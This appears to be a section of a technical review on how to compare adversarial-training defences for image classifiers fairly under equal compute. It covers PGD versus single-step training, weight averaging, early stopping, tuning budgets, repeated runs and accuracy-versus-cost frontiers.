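The untested defences could prove weak or strong. On the late-2020 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, four published defences had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%, so publication did not guarantee that a defence worked. Gradient penalties looked weak on ImageNet in Finlay and Oberman's tests, but five years later Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a different network and brought them close to three-step PGD training.

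## What makes a comparison fair when defences cost different amounts?

A fair comparison gives every defence the same training compute, tuning effort and general-purpose improvements, and repeats the test at more than one budget. Published comparisons often hold only the number of epochs constant, or nothing. This matters because settings unrelated to the defence can shift robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 8 points, while the five most robust methods in the FastAT Benchmark are within 0.8 points of each other.

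### Five rules for one pair of defences

Take a ResNet-50 and train it on ImageNet with either three-step or ten-step PGD. By the 2K+3 count, the two methods need 9 and 23 units of compute per image, where one unit is a forward pass. Suppose that three-step training runs for 90 epochs. What ten-step training gets then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Three-step PGD | Ten-step PGD | Favours | Works against |
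|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 90 epochs | 90 epochs | Methods with many passes per image | Single-step methods |
| Equal passes | 90 epochs | 35 epochs | Methods with few passes per image | Methods whose passes run unusually fast |
| Equal time on the same hardware | 90 epochs | 33 to 35 epochs | Methods built from standard operations | New methods with unoptimised code |
| Equal tuning budget | 23 trial runs | 9 trial runs | Methods with short runs and few settings | Methods with long runs or many settings |
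| Each method at its best | No limit | No limit | Groups with the most compute | Everyone else's methods |

When every method trains for the same number of epochs, ten-step training uses 2.6 times as much compute, so if it wins, we can't tell whether the stronger attack or the extra compute was responsible. Pan and Yao train every method for 100 epochs, and their project page describes the methods as competing "on equal footing". On Tiny-ImageNet, however, N-FGSM could have trained for 350 epochs in the time that PGD training with weight averaging took for 100. The longer run might have made it more robust or triggered catastrophic overfitting. Equal epochs do suit the narrower question of how much a network learns from each image it sees.

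Leaderboards roughly follow the last rule. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 record by 3.0 points, but the network they trained with the same FLOPs as the previous record holder gained only 0.9. The other 2.1 points came with more training compute. Readers can separate the two gains only because the group also trained the compute-matched network.

### A compute-matched example

Training for 90 epochs at 9 units per image per epoch takes 810 units per image, and training for 35 epochs at 23 units takes 805. On ImageNet-1k, either run takes about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or roughly 300 V100 GPU-hours at the speed of Xie and colleagues' 2018 runs.

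The 35-epoch run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. Stopping a 90-epoch run at epoch 35 would not be equivalent, because much of the improvement comes when the learning rate drops. In CIFAR-10 runs from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), the learning rate first fell at epoch 100 of 200, and robust accuracy peaked shortly afterwards.

No study covered here compares ten-step training for 35 epochs with three-step training for 90 epochs on ImageNet, but Singh and colleagues' results with a small ConvNeXt allow a rough guess. Going from 50 to 300 epochs added 2.0 points of robust accuracy. If equal percentage increases in epochs bring equal gains, going from 35 to 90 epochs would add about 1.1 points. Ten-step training would therefore have to be more than 1.1 points better at equal epochs to be better at equal compute. In the same study,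 a second attack step added 1.1 points and a third added 0.7, so seven more steps might or might not add enough to make up the difference.

The same 810 units would pay for very different runs of other defences:

| Training | Units per image | Epochs for 810 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 270 |
| Single-step | 5 | 162 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 6 | 135 |
| Three-step PGD | 9 | 90 |
| GradAlign | 15 | 54 |
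| Ten-step PGD | 23 | 35 |
| Ten-step TRADES | 27 | 30 |

A single-step method may gain little from 162 epochs on the same images. Its developers might do better to use the extra compute to train a larger network, as Shafahi and colleagues did with free training and a ResNet-152. This is legitimate, but the larger network also needs more compute for every prediction, so a comparison that allows it should report the compute used for both training and prediction.

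### Passes or hours

Equal passes and equal time lead to almost the same number of epochs for the two PGD methods, but not for ELLE and GradAlign. By the pass count, ELLE uses 14 units per image and GradAlign uses 15, so ELLE would get 107 epochs for every 100 of GradAlign. By Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 times, ELLE would get 191.

Comparing hours favours established methods, because ordinary passes run on better-tuned software than double backpropagation does. A second-order defence therefore looks slow partly for reasons its inventors can't control, but anyone who rents GPUs still pays for that slowness. Hours measure what a defence costs today, while passes give a better idea of what it might cost with good software. If the two measures rank defences differently, the ranking depends on the implementation.

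Within one family of methods, the pass count is also a good guide to other resource use. Debenedetti and colleagues sampled their GPUs' power draw during training and found that electricity use grew as the 0.95th power of FLOPs, so ten times the FLOPs took about nine times the electricity. All their runs used plain PGD training or TRADES, so the result doesn't cover double backpropagation.

### Weight averaging

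Even perfectly matched compute leaves room for unfairness, because some improvements work with almost any defence and cost next to nothing. Weight averaging is an example. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the program keeps a smoothed copy, θ̄, and uses this copy for testing. After each update, it computes

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.9995, the value in the FastAT Benchmark, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10. These are the results for PGD training:

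| Dataset | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging | Change in clean accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 50.49% | −3.0 points | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.44% | 26.90% | −1.5 points | 4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.04% | 19.77% | −3.3 points | none |

Averaging adds 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, about eight times the gap between the first and fifth methods in the benchmark, so it matters which other methods used it. Pan and Yao state that they applied it to every method, but they also list PGD training with and without it, which contradicts that statement.

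On all three datasets, plain PGD training used slightly less memory than every other method, as it would if it alone kept no second copy of the weights. Probably only the plain PGD runs lacked weight averaging, but this is an inference that would need to be checked against the benchmark's configuration files.

If the inference is right, it undermines the benchmark's main claim, that well-designed single-step methods can "match or surpass" PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 18 single-step methods beat plain PGD training, but none beats PGD training with averaging. Comparing them with the plain version credits the single-step methods with a gain that averaging produced. Only LIET beats the averaged version, and only on Tiny-ImageNet. The claim that several methods come close with less than half the compute still holds.

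### Early stopping and training settings

The choice of when to stop training can matter even more. Rice and colleagues found that after the learning rate first drops, a network keeps getting more robust on its training images but less robust on test images, which they call robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects multi-step training.

Rice and colleagues found that PGD training on CIFAR-10 reached 56.8% robust accuracy at its best point but ended at 48.6%. When they reran TRADES, it similarly fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end. The published TRADES figure of 56.6% came from a network whose training had stopped early, so TRADES seems to lead by 8 points when compared with fully trained PGD. The lead disappears when both stop early. They conclude that early stopping alone could match nearly all the improvements on PGD training that other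 groups had published by early 2020.

Robust accuracy fell further on ImageNet. At a perturbation size of 4/255, it dropped from a best of 37.3% to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs, with large variation between those epochs. The best figures are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point. Setting aside some training images for this purpose avoids the problem. Early stopping also saves compute. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the second half of the 200 epochs did more harm than good.

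Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings that 21 earlier papers had used on CIFAR-10. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and batches contained between 32 and 256 images. The papers also used three different values of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Pang and colleagues found that a small change in this one setting could cost more than 7 points of robust accuracy. They then varied other settings one at a time. The table sets some of their results beside the two larger effects:

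| Change | Dataset and network | Attack | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version instead of the last | ImageNet | PGD | +22.8 |
| Best version instead of the last | CIFAR-10 | 10-step PGD | +8.2 |
| Batches of 128 instead of 512 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 10-step PGD | +6.4 |
| The same, with the learning rate adjusted for the larger batch | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 10-step PGD | +1.1 |
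| Weight averaging | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | +6.2 |
| Momentum SGD instead of AdamW as the optimiser | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | +6.1 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | +0.7 |
| Raising the learning rate gradually at the start | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | −0.1 to −0.4 |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class. The two batch-size rows show how easily a comparison can mislead. Enlarging the batch to fill a bigger GPU loses 6.4 points, but changing the learning rate recovers most of them. The AdamW figure may also partly reflect a poor learning rate, since the optimiser table gives only one.

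Better training settings can also put an old method ahead of newer ones. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with their improved settings, it outperformed every method then on the AutoAttack leaderboard for CIFAR-10. They warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

Some evidence suggests that the problem shrinks with more data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the loss function and weight averaging made a large difference without synthetic images and a smaller one with a million of them. But they used averaging only in 400-epoch runs and compared these with 100-epoch runs without it, so the apparent effect of averaging includes the effect of training for four times as long.

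### Can one recipe suit every method?

Training every method with identical settings, as Pan and Yao do, can still be unfair because any shared recipe suits some methods better than others. Pan and Yao's recipe raises and lowers the learning rate smoothly in one cycle, much like the schedule that Wong and colleagues used for single-step training. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that every smooth schedule they tried reached a lower peak robust accuracy than a schedule with sudden drops. The shared schedule may therefore lower the PGD baseline's robust accuracy, although Rice and colleagues didn't test weight averaging, which could change the result.

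Requiring every defence to use the same network can distort a comparison more than requiring the same training schedule. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty worked on a ResNet-50 only after they replaced ReLU with GeLU, a change that made little difference to PGD training. A benchmark that required ReLU would have all but ruled out the gradient penalty.

It is better to report two sets of results, one with a shared recipe and one with each method's settings tuned on an equal budget, than to let every group choose its own recipe. Free choice would bring back the inconsistencies that Pang and colleagues found. If the ranking is the same in both sets, the recipe didn't cause it. Reporting both roughly doubles the number of final runs, and the tuning takes additional compute.

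### Tuning is part of the cost

Tuning can take far more compute than the final run. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) trained three networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with every combination of up to nine settings. They covered 19,208 configurations in about 50,000 GPU-hours, although no run lasted longer than 16 epochs. They used two and a half times as many GPU-hours as Singh and colleagues' entire ImageNet study, though on a mix of older GPUs.

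They also tested whether a network that starts with ordinary training should switch to new settings when adversarial training begins. Allowing a different learning rate, momentum and batch size in each phase raised the number of combinations eightfold, from 320 to 2,560. On average, the best combination lowered the error on attacked images by 5% in relative terms, so an error of 60% would fall to 57%. That gain is useful, but a group that can search only the smaller space would report a weaker result for the same defence.

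Tuning one method more than another can make it look better even when the two are equally good, because researchers report the best setting they find. Suppose robust accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point and follows a normal curve. The best of five settings will then beat the average by about 1.2 points, and the best of 20 by about 1.9. A new method tuned over 20 settings would therefore seem about 0.7 points better than an equally good baseline tuned over five.

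An equal tuning budget can mean an equal number of trials or equal compute. Equal trials let methods with longer runs use more compute. With equal compute, single-step training gets 46 trials for every ten of ten-step PGD training, if all trials run for the same number of epochs. Neither version accounts for earlier tuning by other groups, which PGD training has had for years and a new method has not had at all. The best a comparison can do is retune the old and new methods over equally wide ranges and report how many settings it tried for each.

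Ten full-length trials of the compute-matched ImageNet example would take about 3,000 GPU-hours per defence, so most groups need a way to tune settings with less compute. Mendes and colleagues found that results from single-step or short-attack training correlate well with results from longer PGD training under the same settings. Screening settings with the shorter attacks made their search up to 2.1 times as efficient. This screening is risky near the point where single-step training collapses, because a learning rate that ruins single-step training might work well for PGD training.

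### What a single run can show

A single run is enough to show that a defence can reach a certain accuracy under a certain attack, or to establish a large difference between two methods known to be stable. It can't show how often a method fails or establish a small difference.

How much results vary between runs depends on the method. In the FastAT Benchmark, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs for both LIET and averaged PGD training. If that figure is right, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by less than about 0.4 points in 95% of comparisons. Single-step training with a random start varied far more, so the result of one run is a poor predictor of the next.

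If a method collapses in one training run out of three on average, a single run will still succeed two times out of three. Three runs are better, but they reveal little about rare failures. Even if all three succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 runs without a failure. That is impractical on ImageNet, so evidence about reliability will have to come mostly from smaller datasets, where catastrophic overfitting may occur at a different rate.

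Large studies often rely on single runs because repeating them would take too much compute. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't repeat any configuration in their scaling study, and they name the lack of confidence intervals as a limitation. Relying on single runs is less of a problem when identifying a trend across hundreds of networks than when ranking two.

### Accuracy-against-cost frontiers

A table sorted by accuracy hides the cost, and a table sorted by cost hides the accuracy. A frontier shows both. Plot each method's robust accuracy against its training time, and discard every method for which another is at least as fast and more robust. The methods that remain form the frontier. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao found six:

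| Method on the frontier | Time (s) | Robust accuracy | Extra time over previous row (s) | Extra accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8,109 | 14.87% | – | – |
| FGSM with a random start | 8,129 | 16.33% | 20 | 1.46 |
| N-FGSM | 8,163 | 18.79% | 34 | 2.46 |
| FGSM-UAP | 10,994 | 18.90% | 2,831 | 0.11 |
| FGSM-PGI | 11,200 | 19.55% | 206 | 0.65 |
| LIET | 11,463 | 19.88% | 263 | 0.33 |

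The last two columns are the most useful. The first two methods are on the frontier only because they were less than a minute faster than N-FGSM in runs of over two hours, so there is no practical reason to choose them. FGSM-UAP takes a third more time than N-FGSM for a gain smaller than its variation between runs. The practical choice is between N-FGSM and LIET, which takes 40% more time and gains 1.1 points. FGSM-PGI would drop off the frontier if the comparison counted memory, because it needs four times as much as LIET and is less robust.

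A method can be good without being on the frontier. PGD training with averaging misses the frontier by 0.11 points, about as much as chance could produce, and on both CIFAR datasets it is the most robust method on the frontier.

The frontier also has only one point for each method, measured with one network and 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, LIET took little more than a third of the time of averaged PGD training, and the benchmark doesn't show how well LIET would perform if it trained for as long. A fair frontier needs a curve for each method, measured at several compute budgets.

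### Comparing fitted curves

If each method is tested at several compute budgets, researchers can fit a curve of accuracy against compute for each one. They can then compare the methods' accuracy at the same compute or, often more informatively, calculate how many times as much compute one method needs to match the other's accuracy.

The line that Stalder and colleagues fitted to earlier CIFAR-10 networks rises by 4.2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, LIET would need about 1.3 times as much compute to close its 0.5-point deficit against averaged PGD training, which took 2.7 times as long to train. LIET would therefore score higher at equal compute if single-step training improves with compute as fast as the multi-step methods behind most of that line, but nobody has established that it does.

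One way to get such a curve is from an envelope. Bartoldson and colleagues plotted the loss of all their networks during training, took the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fitted a power law to these points. The envelope uses the best combination of network size and training length at each level of compute, so a badly chosen network doesn't put either defence at a disadvantage. Debenedetti and colleagues made a similar fit to the best network in each range of compute. The best network in a range tends to be better by luck alone when the range contains more networks, so each range should contain about the same number.

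Fitted curves are most reliable within the range of compute that the runs covered. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the same kind of data in three ways, which predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, several thousand times the compute of their largest run. By their conversion, the lowest and highest predictions differ by roughly 10 points of robust accuracy. If the curves of two defences cross only far outside the tested range, it hasn't been shown that their ranking reverses.

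### What an ImageNet comparison should report

For a reader to judge whether a comparison on ImageNet is fair, researchers should report the following for every defence:

- Training compute in forward-pass equivalents and in FLOPs, with separate figures for ordinary pretraining and for generating any synthetic images.
- GPU-hours, the GPU model and number of GPUs, the numerical precision, and peak memory.
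- Results at three or more budgets, each with a complete learning-rate schedule.
- The number of settings tried and the compute that tuning took.
- The rule for choosing the final version of the network. Setting aside 10,000 training images for this leaves over 99% of them for training and keeps the 50,000 validation images for the final test.
- The number of runs, their average and spread, and every run that failed.
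- Clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on the same 5,000 or more validation images, with the result for each image.
- The compute needed for one prediction, and for attacking one image.

The comparison should also include a multi-step PGD baseline with the same weight averaging, early stopping, data augmentation and pretrained weights as the new method. If the new method can't use one of these, the researchers should say so and still use it in the baseline.

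Testing at several budgets adds less compute than one might expect. With budgets of 90, 270 and 810 units per image, the two smaller runs together use 44% as much compute as the largest run. Repeating the largest run twice would add 200% of its compute, while repeating the 270-unit run twice would add only 67%. A group with limited compute could therefore run all three budgets once and repeat only the 270-unit run.
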